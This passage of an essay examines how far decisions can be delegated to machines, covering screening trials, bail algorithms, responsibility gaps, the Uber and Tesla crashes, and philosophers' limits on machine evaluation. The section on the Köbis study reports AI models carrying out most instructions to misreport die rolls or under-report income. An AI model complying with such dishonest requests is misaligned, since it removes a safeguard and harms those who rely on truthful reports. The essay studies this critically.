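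The final results appeared in *The Lancet* in January 2026. In *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, Gommers, Hernström and colleagues report that screening with AI caught 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% without it. Both methods correctly cleared 98.5% of women without cancer. According to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*, AI reduced radiologists' reading by 44%.

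The main measure was interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next screening round. There were 82 with AI and 93 without. Headlines reported a 12% reduction, but the confidence interval runs from a 35% reduction to an 18% increase. The trial was designed to show that AI was at most 20% worse, and it did. It therefore gives stronger support for using AI to save radiologists' time than for the claim that AI reduces interval cancers.

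MASAI is still a strong counterexample to the idea that combining people and AI makes decisions worse. However, it compared radiologists using AI only with radiologists working alone. Without a group whose images were read only by the AI, the trial can't show whether the radiologists improved on the machine. It also mixed augmentation with delegation, since the radiologists judged the images but the software determined how many radiologists read each woman's images.

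### Handing over only some cases

Concentrating people's attention where they add most can beat both the people and the machine. Suppose the 1,000 cases from before are of two kinds, 800 routine and 200 unusual, and people and the machine make these numbers of errors:

| | 800 routine cases | 200 unusual cases | All 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People decide everything | 88 | 12 | 100 |
| The machine decides everything | 16 | 44 | 60 |
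| The machine decides routine cases, people the rest | 16 | 12 | 28 |

Splitting the cases reduces the error rate to 2.8%. Nobody reviews the machine's 800 decisions, so people can't overturn the correct ones. But the benefit depends on telling the two kinds of case apart. If people kept 200 cases at random, the error rate would be 6.8%, which is worse than leaving everything to the machine.

*Designing Algorithmic Delegates* (Greenwood, Levy and colleagues, 2025) presents a general model of this arrangement. The person and the machine each see only some features of a case. The person sorts cases into categories by the features she can see, compares the machine's average performance in each category with her own, and lets the machine act without review in the categories where it does better.

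The machine that performs best by itself may be a poor one to delegate to. Greenwood and colleagues use the example of an agent that books flights, and some invented prices show how this can happen. Suppose the right price limit for a traveller's business trips is always $400, while for her personal trips it is $200 in cheap weeks and $300 in expensive ones. She knows what kind of trip she is taking but not what the market is doing, and the agent knows only the market. If half her trips are of each kind, the agent that performs best across all of them sets a limit of $300 in cheap weeks and $350 in expensive ones. On personal trips, its limit is $100 too high in cheap weeks and $50 too high in expensive ones, while her own guess of $250 would always be $50 off. On business trips she already knows the right limit, so she has no reason to use the agent.

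An agent that sets limits of $200 and $300 is right about every personal trip. It would be terrible at business trips, but the traveler books those herself. A designer who tested the two agents on all her trips would therefore choose the wrong one.

In practice she might just tell the agent what kind of trip it is. Greenwood and colleagues argue that people can't explain everything they know, and some such gap will usually remain. They also show that finding the best delegate can be computationally very hard, although it often works quite well to redesign the delegate repeatedly for the cases people actually hand over.

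The model assumes that people know how well the machine does in each category. The hotel-review experiment suggests that they often don't, especially when they are weak at the task themselves. Direct evidence is also scarce. Vaccaro and colleagues found only three experiments that divided the work between people and AI in advance, and the average gain of 0.22 was very uncertain. An organisation would have to measure the error rates of both its people and the machine in each category before relying on such a split.

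### Which mistakes are worse?

All these comparisons count errors equally, but some errors can do much more harm than others. Suppose the 1,000 cases are people who may have cancer, and the machine misses 40 cancers and raises 20 false alarms, while the doctors miss 10 cancers and raise 90 false alarms. The machine makes fewer errors (60 against 100), but the doctors do less harm if a missed cancer is more than about 2.3 times as bad as a false alarm.

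The obvious reply is to adjust the machine so that it raises the alarm more readily. That may well be the right thing to do, but somebody has to say how much worse a missed cancer is. The same applies to bail. Let *q* be the probability that a defendant will flee if released, and suppose that releasing someone who flees is *k* times as bad as jailing someone who would have come back. Jailing does less expected harm when

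*q* > 1/(1 + *k*).

If letting someone flee is as bad as jailing someone needlessly, a judge should jail defendants whose risk of fleeing is above 50%. If letting someone flee is four times as bad, the threshold drops to 20%, and if jailing someone needlessly is four times as bad, it rises to 80%. Two judges could therefore agree about every defendant's risk and still disagree about whether to jail most of those whose risk is between 20% and 80%.

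Recht calls this "metrical determinism", meaning that the choice of score determines which decision counts as best. Better data can improve the estimate of *q*, but records of past defendants don't contain the value of *k*. A city that adopted Kleinberg and colleagues' algorithm could reduce crime by up to a quarter or jailing by up to two fifths, but it would have to choose one or a mixture of the two.

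## Who answers for a decision that a machine made?

Suppose a city lets an algorithm make bail decisions by itself, and it jails a man who would have come back for his trial. He loses his job while he waits. The city council chose how to weigh needless jailing against missed court dates, and a company trained the algorithm on old cases, but nobody on the council or at the company had heard of him. He can reasonably ask who wronged him, and it isn't obvious that anyone did.

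### The responsibility gap

A responsibility gap is a harm that a machine causes and for which it would be unfair to hold any person responsible. Matthias, in *The responsibility gap* (2004), argued that learning machines would produce more and more of them. His argument runs roughly like this:

1. It is fair to hold someone responsible for an outcome only if she knew the relevant facts and had enough control to act differently.
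2. With an ordinary machine, the maker or the user has that knowledge and control.
3. A machine that keeps learning changes its own rules after it leaves the factory, so for some of what it does, neither of them has enough.
4. The machine can't be responsible either.
5. So for some of what it does, nobody is responsible.

Matthias thinks the operating manual of an ordinary machine transfers control from the maker to the user. The manual describes what the machine will do, and the user accepts responsibility for that by switching it on. If she burns her house down with a candle, she is at fault, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is. A manual can't transfer control this way when the maker can't predict the machine's behaviour.

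One of his examples is a set of lifts that learn the traffic patterns of an office tower. One day they leave an executive waiting for half an hour on the 34th floor, and he misses an important meeting. Nobody programmed them to do that. The manufacturer may have proved that the lifts will eventually minimise overall waiting times. But they learn by trial and error, so some errors are part of how they work and not a defect.

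Robert Sparrow argued against blaming the machine in "Killer Robots" (2007), an article about weapons. He said that holding someone responsible makes sense only if they can be punished, and that a thing that can't suffer can't be punished. Sparrow and Flenady (2025), in *The Testimony Gap*, add that people tell remorse from mere annoyance by looking at faces and listening to voices, which they can't do with something that looks like a filing cabinet. They admit that this is controversial, since many philosophers think that having feelings doesn't depend on having a particular kind of body. A simpler reason not to blame today's machines is that fining or dismantling one hurts only its owner.

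### Do existing rules close the gap?

Many writers think there is no gap in responsibility. The philosopher Carissa Véliz, whom Sparrow and Flenady quote, calls algorithms tools and says that "moral agents are fully responsible for the tools they create and use."

The law also has long experience of holding people responsible for things they can't fully predict. Employers generally have to pay for harm their employees do in the course of their work, even if they were careful in hiring and training them. Manufacturers can be liable for harm from a defective product even if they weren't careless. Someone who keeps a tiger usually has to pay for the harm it does, precisely because tigers are unpredictable.

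Negligence law bears most directly on Matthias's point about foresight, because someone can be negligent for taking an unreasonable risk even if she didn't foresee the exact accident. If a bail algorithm handles 50,000 defendants a year and needlessly jails 2% of them, that is 1,000 people. The city and the company can both foresee that number, even though nobody can foresee which people will be jailed. Similarly, the lift manufacturer couldn't predict the executive's wait, but it could have predicted that somebody would wait too long and capped waits at five minutes.

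Matthias accepts that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling such lifts without a proper warning, but he treats this as separate from responsibility for the particular wait. He seems to separate the two too quickly. We hold a driver who runs a red light responsible for hitting a pedestrian without asking whether she could have predicted which pedestrian she would hit.

But liability without fault only settles who pays. It can't supply someone to blame if everyone took reasonable care. If the city tested its algorithm thoroughly and heard appeals quickly, the jailed man might get compensation and still have nobody to resent. Matthias's own example of ordinary bad luck suggests that society can live with this. A technician on Earth loses a remote-controlled Mars vehicle because of a sandstorm and a 20-minute signal delay, nobody is at fault, and the public bears the cost. But it is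 easier to accept that nobody is to blame when the loss is a vehicle than when it is a man's freedom.

In practice, the man's bigger problem may be finding out who was careless. Dozens of programmers, managers and suppliers may have worked on the algorithm, a situation the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum described as the problem of many hands. Somebody may well be at fault, so this isn't a gap in Matthias's sense, but that distinction makes little difference to someone who can't find out who it was. A rule that makes one organisation liable by default would help him more than a search for the culprit.

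### Gaps that might be welcome

John Danaher argues in "Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps" (2022) that some responsibility gaps are good, namely those that arise when every option seriously wrongs someone or sacrifices something important. The doctor with one intensive-care bed will let down either Alma or Bruno. According to Danaher, people cope with such choices by persuading themselves that there was a right answer, by bearing the burden, or by passing the choice to somebody else, who then has to bear it. Delegating the choice to a machine could be less harmful because nobody has to bear the burden, but only if people accept that nobody is to blame afterwards.

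Blaming a doctor for a shortage of beds is cruel, and fear of blame might make her choose badly. Letting software choose would spare her, but the hospital's managers would have to answer for that decision. Tossing a coin would spare her too, and *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) points out that someone who settles an important matter with a coin still has to answer for doing it that way.

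Danaher's argument is also more convincing when applied to the doctor than to the people who decided how many beds to buy. If software quietly assigns the last bed every night, people may stop seeing the shortage as the result of anyone's decision, even though a few more beds would have prevented most of the tragic choices.

### Meaningful human control

Other philosophers would prefer to prevent gaps in responsibility. Campaigners and diplomats began using the phrase "meaningful human control" in debates about weapons, without settling what it meant. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven tried to define it for autonomous systems in general. They hold that a person's presence isn't enough, since someone who presses a button whenever a light comes on controls almost nothing. They propose two conditions, tracking and tracing, which they adapted from a theory of free will by John Martin Fischer and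 Mark Ravizza.

Tracking means that the system responds to the human reasons that matter in the situation, and to the facts those reasons depend on. We can test this by asking what the system would do in different circumstances. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe an image classifier that told wolves from huskies very successfully. It turned out to be detecting the snow in the background of most of the wolf photographs, so it would have labelled a husky in the snow a wolf. Similarly, software that gives Bruno the bed may be right tonight, but if it would have given him the bed even after he had refused a ventilator, it isn't tracking a reason that plainly matters.

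Tracing means that the outcome leads back to at least one designer or user of the system who understood what it could do and knew she might have to answer for it. A drunk driver may be unable to control her car when it crashes, but she is responsible because she chose to drink when she knew she would be driving. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven apply the same reasoning to pilots whose aircraft can swerve automatically to avoid a collision. A pilot should check before take-off that the system will let him do his duty. If he fails to check and the system then locks him into a collision, he is responsible. The designers are responsible if he checked properly but they had misunderstood their own system.

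On this account, meaningful human control neither requires a person to approve each decision nor follows from that approval. The official with 72 seconds for each file is in the loop, but the software may fail to respond to reasons that obviously matter, and she may have no idea how it works.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven say that a system can be under meaningful human control while it pursues bad goals, and that the relevant reasons may be those of operators, designers or legislators. If a city council cares a great deal about missed court dates and very little about needless jailing, an algorithm that jails almost everyone could be under the council's control, and the people jailed would know to blame the council.

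It is also demanding. If nobody understands a learning system well enough, the tracing condition fails, and the natural conclusion is that nobody should use the system for that job. A city can give up a bail algorithm without giving up all learning machines, which Matthias thought was unrealistic. If the city knowingly uses an algorithm that nobody understands, it is answerable for that choice.

### The nearest person takes the blame

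After an accident involving an automated system, the public often blames the wrong person. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, compares the system's human operator to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver. As the nearest person, the operator takes the blame for something she barely controlled, which protects the technology's reputation.

One of her examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct gauge for the water in a crucial tank, so operators judged the level from another tank, which stayed full. They concluded that there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps, and over a third of the core melted. Newspapers blamed human error, but the clogged pipe that started the trouble had been causing problems for weeks, and managers had chosen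 not to shut the reactor down.

Rules can create the same mismatch between responsibility and control. American regulations make the pilot directly responsible for operating an aircraft, although software controls it for most of the flight. The regulator also counts an autopilot as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over in an emergency. If the handover then goes wrong, only the pilot can officially have failed.

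Elish doesn't claim that operators always take the blame. With the Therac-25 radiation machine, the blame fell on the manufacturer. The overdoses became public nearly two years after the first one, and by then months of investigation had found the fault in the software. She suggests that moral crumple zones tend to form straight after a highly publicised accident, before anyone knows much about the machine. Her cases can't show how common these zones are, though. The operators at Three Mile Island also did make serious mistakes, and their treatment was unfair because other people's mistakes got less attention.

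### Two fatal crashes

In March 2018, one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, was in the car to watch the road and take over in an emergency. The car's software did not recognise Herzberg as a pedestrian. Volvo, which made the car, had fitted automatic braking that would probably have stopped it in time, but Uber's system switched the braking off. Within days, according to Elish, the local police chief said that Uber was probably not at fault and did not rule out charges against the driver.

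Elish wrote before the case ended. In its 2019 final report, the US National Transportation Safety Board found that the probable cause was Vasquez's failure to watch the road because she was looking at her phone. It also criticised Uber for assessing risks badly, supervising its drivers poorly and doing too little to prevent their complacency. Prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against Uber, which settled with Herzberg's family. Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023, and a judge gave her three years of supervised probation.

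Vasquez's case only partly fits Elish's idea. She could have watched the road but didn't. However, she was alone with a task that people do badly, as Bainbridge had explained decades earlier, and Uber had recently cut the number of people in each car from two to one. Uber also controlled the software and the brakes. The company paid compensation, but only Vasquez was convicted of a crime.

*Benavides v. Tesla* went differently. In April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with its driver-assistance system, Autopilot, switched on. He went through an intersection at about 62 miles an hour while bending down to look for his phone (Insurance Journal, 2026). The car hit a parked SUV and the couple standing beside it, killing 22-year-old Naibel Benavides Leon and severely injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. McGee had his foot on the accelerator, which overrode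 the car's automatic speed control. He admitted fault but testified that he had trusted the technology too much. Tesla argued that he alone was to blame and that the car wasn't defective, according to CBT News.

In August 2025, a federal jury found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%. Straight Arrow News' *Jury finds Tesla partially liable in deadly Autopilot crash* explains how Tesla came to owe $243 million. The jury put the victims' losses at $129 million, and Tesla's share was about $43 million. Tesla also had to pay all of the $200 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish a defendant and deter others. More than four fifths of what Tesla owed was therefore punishment for its own conduct. The judge upheld the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla appealed.

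A trade association of manufacturers supports the appeal, arguing that the verdict would improperly punish carmakers for failing to prevent reckless driving (Kang, 2026, *Biz Group Urges 11th Circ. To Toss $243M Tesla Crash Verdict*). An association of plaintiffs' lawyers replies that liability gives companies a reason to make safer products (Curley, 2026, *Plaintiffs Bar Says $243M Tesla Verdict Doesn't Hurt Innovation*). Both groups have an interest in the outcome, but the lawyers have the better argument about distraction. A company whose car does most of the steering can foresee that some drivers will stop paying attention. It can monitor them, limit where the system works, or choose a more modest name than Autopilot. Making both the company and the driver responsible gives each a reason to be careful.

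The verdict shows that a court can blame a careless driver without excusing the company. The jury's percentages are judgments, since no experiment could show that McGee caused exactly 67% of a death. The verdict came six years after the crash, when jurors could hear evidence about the car's design, whereas the police chief in Tempe spoke within days. This fits Elish's suggestion about timing, although two cases are only weak evidence for it.

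### Cheating through a machine

Delegation can also change how people behave before anything goes wrong. In *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (*Nature*, 2025), Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues asked people to roll a die ten times in private and report the results. Participants earned one cent for each point they reported. An honest person would earn 35 cents on average, while someone who reported ten sixes would earn 60.

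Some people reported the rolls themselves, and others had a machine do it. The way they instructed the machine made a large difference.

| How people reported their rolls | Share who were honest |
|---|---|
| Reported the rolls themselves | 95% |
| Told the machine what to report for each number | About 75% |
| Chose example data to train the machine | About 50% |
| Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | About 15% |

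The first experiment had 597 participants. A second, with 801, let people choose whether to delegate, and honesty rates among those who delegated were very similar. The dial had seven settings, which gave people more ways to cheat a little, but the pattern held when Köbis and colleagues analysed the reported numbers directly.

Their explanation is that people dislike seeing themselves as dishonest. Someone who writes a rule to report every 1 as a 6 can't avoid knowing she is lying. If she turns a dial towards profit instead, the machine misreports without her having to spell that out. She could still foresee the result, so there is no responsibility gap. The researchers asked a separate group to predict what a machine would do after training on each set of examples, and most people predicted correctly. A manager who tells an AI agent to increase debt collections by 20%, and doesn't ask how,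 is in much the same position.

In further experiments, people gave their instructions in ordinary language, either to another person or to an AI model. In the die-rolling task, they were not noticeably more likely to ask a machine to cheat than to ask a person. But the machines complied much more often. Human agents carried out only about 25% to 40% of the instructions to cheat fully, although refusing cost them money. The models carried out about 95% of such instructions in the die-rolling task, and about 60% in a task about under-reporting income for tax. A person who may refuse to cheat can therefore be a safeguard, and replacing that person with a machine may remove it unintentionally.

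The stakes were a few cents, and the rates may be different today because the models tested (GPT-4, GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet) are now old. Adding an explicit ban on misreporting die rolls to the end of each user's instructions worked best, while general reminders about honesty were less effective. Relying on specific bans is awkward for companies because someone has to think of each kind of cheating in advance.

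### The testimony gap

Machines also make claims that people act on. Sparrow and Flenady argue that if a machine can't be responsible for what it does, it can't be responsible for what it says either. They call the result a testimony gap.

They rely on the philosopher Robert Brandom, who thinks that claiming something means committing oneself to defend it with reasons and to act accordingly. In one of his examples, a two-year-old walks into a room and announces that the house is on fire, with no idea that this is a reason to run. She has said the words but hasn't really made the claim. Brandom also imagines a parrot that reliably squawks "That is red!" at red things. A listener can infer that something red is nearby, much as they could from a light meter, but the parrot isn't committed to anything and can't defend what it says.

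On this view, a machine's output and a person's word give different kinds of reasons for belief. When a radiologist says that a scan is clear, the patient can ask her why, and she may face consequences if she was careless. When software produces the same sentence, the patient needs to know how often the software is right about scans like his. He can ask a chatbot for its reasons, but its answer is more output, which needs checking in the same way.

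Sparrow and Flenady go further and claim that the output gives no reason for belief unless a person vouches for the machine. That sounds too strong, because somebody who has tested the parrot on a thousand objects has a good reason to trust it, whether or not anyone else vouches for it. Sparrow and Flenady would answer that the tester is then vouching for it herself. This makes their claim less surprising, but it still draws attention to who has vouched for a machine and for which uses. For instance, a doctor in a hurry might use the scan software on a child when a regulator has approved it only for adults.

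It also matters for the official who reviews benefit decisions. If a claimant asks why she stopped his payments, "the software said so" may excuse her, but it doesn't justify the decision. To justify it, she would need to check the facts herself or have good reason to think the software is reliable in cases like his. She can't check the facts in 72 seconds, and she has no good reason to trust the software unless her agency has tested it and told her the results.

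## Are there decisions a machine should never make, however accurate it is?

Suppose the city repairs its bail algorithm. It tests the software properly, publishes the error rate, pays for every mistake and shows that the software gets fewer cases wrong than its judges do. A defendant might still object that a machine should not decide whether he goes to jail. If he is right, some limits on delegation don't depend on accuracy, and better software won't remove them.

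### Who sets the goals?

The philosopher James Moor took up this question in *Are There Decisions Computers Should Never Make?* (1979). He distinguished the ability to make a decision from the power to make it. Many people may be able to make a president's decisions, but only the winner of an election has the power to. Similarly, a machine might be able to decide something well, and people might still refuse to let it.

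Moor thought we should judge a machine's ability to make decisions by evidence. When a decision has clear standards, results can be enough. Someone who keeps picking the winning horse is good at betting even if she can't explain her method. But when the standards are fuzzy, as in grading, nobody can count how many of a professor's decisions were "correct", so a sceptic has to look at the professor's reasons instead. Moor saw nothing in principle to stop a machine from giving good reasons too. MYCIN, an early medical program, recommended antibiotics using more than 200 rules and could explain to a doctor how it had reached its conclusions. In a preliminary evaluation, experts found 75% of its recommendations acceptable.

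Moor then rejected three tempting limits on what machines should decide. The first was that machines should never make decisions people want to make themselves, but that would be wrong if a machine's medical decisions saved many more lives. The second was that they should never make decisions people make better, but some work is so dull or dangerous that sparing people from it is worth some loss of quality. The third was that they should never make decisions people can't override. Moor imagined self-driving cars that prevented most road deaths, but accidents rose sharply whenever passengers took over. In that case, it might be better not to let passengers override the car.

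He still held that computers should never decide what our basic goals and values are, or which of them matter most. We judge a machine's decisions by whether they serve our goals. But we judge everything else by our basic goals, such as promoting life and reducing suffering, so we have no further standard for checking a machine's choice of them. And since we want machines to serve our goals, we shouldn't let them replace those goals.

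Moor expected this limit to rule out very little, because people rarely change their basic values. But he included priorities among values, and those come up every day, so the limit seems to reach much further than he thought. For example, the weight that a bail algorithm gives to the risk of flight relative to needless jailing sets a priority between public order and liberty. The algorithm stays within Moor's limit if the city council chose that weight, but not if the software inferred it from past rulings, because then nobody adopted the priority.

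### Deciding and choosing

Moor was partly answering Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT. In the 1960s Weizenbaum had written ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychotherapist, mostly by turning people's statements into questions. He was appalled when some psychiatrists took it as a step towards automatic therapy. In *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), he distinguished deciding, a kind of calculation that a programmer can write down, from choosing, which takes judgement. Judgement draws on a person's whole experience of life, and he thought nobody could reduce it to calculation.

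Weizenbaum admitted that computers could produce legal rulings and psychiatric judgements, and that some might be correct. He still thought nobody should give them the job, because their rulings would rest, as Moor quotes him, "on bases no human being should be willing to accept." His argument assumes that judging a person properly requires understanding human concerns from the inside, and that a computer will never have that understanding.

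Moor replied that this objection wrongly equates a lack of information with a lack of competence. A foreign doctor may treat people better than anyone in their own community can, and a computer may know a great deal about infections without ever having one. If a computer supported its rulings with detailed precedents and a superb theory of justice, it would be hard to fault the basis for them.

The reply is convincing for infections but less so for sentencing, where a judge's reasons may include what ten years in prison would be like, which a machine knows only second-hand. But most judges have never been to prison either. They rely on what other people have told them and on their own capacity to suffer. Weizenbaum needed to show that lacking this capacity makes a machine's ruling unacceptable even when the ruling is correct, but he mostly asserted this without arguing for it.

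### Should machines evaluate anything?

The philosopher Scott Robbins argues for a broader limit in *What machines shouldn’t do* (2025). He argues that people shouldn't delegate evaluative outputs to machines, meaning outputs about what is good, deserved or ought to be done. He thinks people should settle whether an output is suitable for a machine before they worry about controlling the machine, and that attempts to secure meaningful human control have skipped this step.

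Robbins (2020), in *Meaningful human control over opaque machines*, distinguishes describing from evaluating, using the example of software that labels what it finds in a photograph. The labels "man" and "black bag" are descriptions, while "bad" is purely an evaluation. "Suspicious" is what philosophers call a thick term, because it both describes someone and condemns him. Robbins would let the software report that a man is alone and loitering, but leave a person to decide whether he is suspicious.

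He gives four reasons for the limit:

1. Nobody can measure how well a machine evaluates.
2. Evaluating takes moral agency, which machines lack.
3. Machines that evaluate would be in a position to change our values.
4. We judge an evaluation by the considerations behind it, and current AI can't supply them.

Moor's professor is a problem for the first reason. Nobody can measure the accuracy of his grades, but a university can still read his comments to check whether he grades well. So the first reason depends on the fourth. The fourth is harder to assess than it used to be, because a language model can now write a page of reasons for any verdict. Those reasons may be good even if they had little to do with how the model reached the verdict. A reviewer could accept them for the case in front of her, but she couldn't safely assume that the model would decide the next case for the same reasons.

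The third reason is a real concern, although it isn't peculiar to evaluations. In *Recommending Ourselves to Death*, Robbins (2023) gives the example of YouTube, where recommendations influence what people watch, and what they watch then influences the recommendations. People's values could change a great deal this way without anyone having argued for the change. Friends, advertisers and preachers change our values too, but a single recommendation system can influence an enormous number of people at once, perhaps in a direction that nobody intended.

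Others think it would be worse to keep machines out of morality altogether. Formosa and Ryan, replying to an earlier paper that Robbins wrote with Aimee van Wynsberghe, argue that machines with moral skills are probably inevitable as robots enter rich social settings, and that there are strong reasons to keep developing them responsibly. The die-rolling experiments give one reason. When people asked for a false report, human agents often refused and the AI models mostly complied. A machine that refuses because the request is dishonest has made an evaluation. Robbins could answer that a machine needs no moral insight to follow specific bans, but such bans only stop the kinds of cheating that programmers have foreseen.

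His own example also shows how hard it is to separate description from evaluation. We say a man is loitering when we think he has no good reason to be standing around. If he is at a bus stop, we say he is waiting. A software report of "loitering" therefore already contains a judgment about him, and the police officer who reads it may not notice.

### A tumour, a risk score and a ranking

On the standard scale for mammograms, a "suspicious" finding (category 4) is one with more than a 2% but less than a 95% chance of being cancer. Radiologists normally recommend a biopsy for these findings. Software that puts a scan in this category estimates a probability, and a biopsy can later show whether there was a cancer.

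The evaluative step is the choice of 2% as the threshold. At that level of risk, 49 out of 50 biopsies find no cancer, and radiologists decided that finding one cancer justified the other 49 biopsies. People can discuss that number, publish it and change it. The machine only applies it, so this output seems acceptable on any sensible version of Robbins's limit, even though the label sounds evaluative.

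A recidivism score looks like a similar case. It predicts how likely someone is to commit another crime, so it is a description of sorts. But even the description is unreliable, because the records used to build such scores usually show arrests, and the police don't arrest everyone who commits a crime. Judging whether a score is fair requires a second evaluation. COMPAS, a risk score that American courts have used, became notorious in 2016 when the news organisation ProPublica examined its record in Broward County, Florida. Among defendants who weren't charged with a new crime over two years, COMPAS had labelled 44.9% of the Black defendants as higher risk, but only 23.5% of the white ones. Its maker replied that a given score meant about the same risk for both groups.

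Both can be right. Suppose a score sorts two groups of 100 people like this:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled high risk | 50 | 20 |
| Of these, later arrested | 30 (60%) | 12 (60%) |
| Labelled low risk | 50 | 80 |
| Of these, later arrested | 10 (20%) | 16 (20%) |
| Never arrested, but labelled high risk | 20 of 60 (33%) | 8 of 72 (11%) |

A "high risk" label means a 60% chance of arrest in either group, so the score is equally informative about everyone. Yet harmless people in group A are three times as likely to get the label as harmless people in the other group. When the groups' arrest rates differ, no imperfect score can mean the same thing for each group and also have the same false positive and false negative rates in both. Somebody has to choose between these ideas of fairness, because more data can't settle which one to use.

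Susienka, in *Bearing the Moral Weight* (2026), adds that COMPAS was often used alone, though it was never meant to be. A judge who treats "high risk" as "should go to prison" turns a prediction into a recommendation, whatever the tool's makers intended.

A hiring rank is the hardest of the three to defend. Suppose Dana scores 9 out of 10 for technical skill and 5 for teamwork, while Eli scores 6 and 9. With equal weights, Eli wins by 7.5 to 7. If technical skill counts for 70%, Dana wins by 7.8 to 6.9. No later test would show which of them was better, since the company will hire only one, and people can reasonably disagree about what "better" means.

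If managers set the weights, the machine only does their arithmetic. Moor imagines a company announcing that a computer has decided on a 20% layoff, when the computer only identified the employees with the least seniority. The managers made the evaluation themselves. The danger is greater when software learns its weights. Reuters reported in 2018 that Amazon had abandoned a recruiting tool that learned from ten years of mostly male applications and marked down CVs containing the word "women's". The software ranked women as worse engineers, although nobody at Amazon had decided that they were.

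These cases suggest a narrower version of Robbins's limit. A machine may apply an evaluative standard that people have set and can inspect, but it shouldn't supply the standard. This is close to Moor's limit, if we extend his to cover everyday priorities as well as basic values. A difficulty remains because, although people can write down the standard for a biopsy fairly completely, an employer often can't say in advance what would make a candidate right for the job and may only recognise it at the interview.

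### Someone to bear the weight

Moor and Robbins are both concerned with where the standards come from. Susienka's argument would apply even if people had set every standard perfectly and the machine always agreed with human experts. It runs as follows:

1. Judges and doctors have duties to the particular people in front of them, because of their roles.
2. These duties include recognition respect, which is the respect that people are owed simply as human moral agents.
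3. When a decision could change someone's life, this respect requires a person to "bear the moral weight". She has to endorse the decision for this individual and understand what it will mean for him.
4. A machine can't do this.
5. So if a machine decides and nobody takes the decision up, the individual is denied respect even when the decision is correct.

The idea of recognition respect comes from the philosopher Stephen Darwall. Susienka thinks machines can't provide it because they aren't self-conscious and don't share human vulnerability. They might pursue goals, but they can't take responsibility for what they do to someone. Her objection differs from the responsibility gap because she thinks something has gone wrong in her cases even though there is no mistake to answer for.

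Susienka also holds that people who hand over such decisions harm themselves. A judge who has to sentence actual people is repeatedly faced with whether the law is good. She might come to think that a mandatory sentence is cruel, and say so. If software applied the law, that question would come up less often. Susienka follows the philosopher John Dewey in thinking that democracy depends on citizens who feel they share responsibility for how their society is run.

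Her complaint that a machine's verdict is statistical is a weak part of her case. She writes, "I deserve a judgment about my case, not a report about people like me". Grove and Meehl answer this fairly well with their story about Russian roulette, in which the odds matter even to someone who will play only once. Experienced judges also compare the defendant with people they have seen before. Her complaint is stronger when it is about attention, because the defendant may know something important that isn't in the data, and he wants somebody to listen to it.

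The argument depends mostly on the third premise, and it is unclear how much that premise requires. Suppose that software proposes a sentence, and the judge then reads the file, hears the defendant, decides that she agrees and tells him why to his face. She seems to have borne the weight, although she didn't work out the sentence. Susienka objects to reporting an output without endorsing it, so she could accept this arrangement in principle. She doubts that it would last, because reviewers face pressures that make overriding a machine so rare. Her argument therefore supports something like decision ownership, and it counts as much against having a person sign 400 decisions a day as against having no person at all.

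The objection about recognition also counts against much of what judges already do. Some American bail hearings last only a few minutes, and a judge who hears dozens of cases in a morning can't have thought much about what jail would mean for each defendant. If neither the judge nor the software gives the defendant recognition, he might as well have whichever makes fewer mistakes.

Even a real loss of respect has to be weighed against other losses. If judges get 10% of cases wrong and a machine gets 6% wrong, a defendant who insists on a judge adds four percentage points to his risk of a wrong decision. He might think that being heard is worth one extra point but not four. Susienka says that using AI may sometimes be the best option all things considered, and that people who want an AI judge, perhaps because courts have treated them with prejudice, should be able to have one. But letting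 defendants choose isn't a complete answer, because a guilty defendant would pick whichever judge was more likely to let him off, and his victims have an interest in the verdict too.

### Is there a right to a human decision?

Susienka concludes that people have a moral right to a human decision in at least some high-stakes cases, and that the public should work out which ones. She names two legal scholars, John Tasioulas and Aziz Huq, as supporters of such a right. But Huq's "A Right to a Human Decision" (2020) examines the possible grounds for a general right of this kind and rejects it. Huq instead proposes a right to a well-calibrated machine decision that respects due process, privacy and equality. He argues that most of what people want from a human judge is accuracy, equal treatment and a fair procedure, so they have no complaint about being judged by a machine that provides these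 better.

Tasioulas disagrees about procedure, arguing in "Artificial Intelligence, Humanistic Ethics" (2022) that how people reach a decision can matter in itself, and not only because good procedures tend to produce good outcomes. A patient may want almost nothing from a cancer diagnosis except accuracy. But a criminal sentence is also a way for a community to hold one of its members to account, and a machine isn't a member of that community.

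In "Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment" (2019), Kiel Brennan-Marquez and Stephen Henderson argue that people who pass judgement in a democracy should themselves be open to judgement. A juror who convicts someone this year could be a defendant next year, but software never will be. This objection would still hold however accurate software became and however well it explained its decisions. But some human judges don't meet this standard either. An immigration judge who is a citizen will never face deportation, and few people think her job should be abolished for that reason. Role reversal seems better as an argument for juries than as a test of every official decision.

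Religious writers have extended the concern from courts to ordinary life. Paragraphs 102 to 105 of Leo XIV's *Magnifica Humanitas* deal with delegated decisions about work, credit and services. Such decisions are awkward for Susienka's argument, since an applicant for a credit card has no relationship with anyone at the bank and probably doesn't want one. She may prefer being refused by a machine in two seconds to explaining her debts to a stranger.

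In his message for the 2024 World Day of Peace, Leo's predecessor, Francis, offered a reason that might cover such cases. He warned against letting algorithms set aside mercy and forgiveness, or remove the possibility that a person might change and leave the past behind. Software that learns from records will tend to treat people as their records suggest. Programmers can build in some forgiveness, and credit agencies in the United States already have to drop most bad debts from a person's file after seven years. Mercy is harder to build in, because it usually means making an exception for someone who isn't entitled to one. A machine that made the same exception for everyone in the same position would be applying a more lenient rule rather than showing mercy, though that rule might well be fairer.

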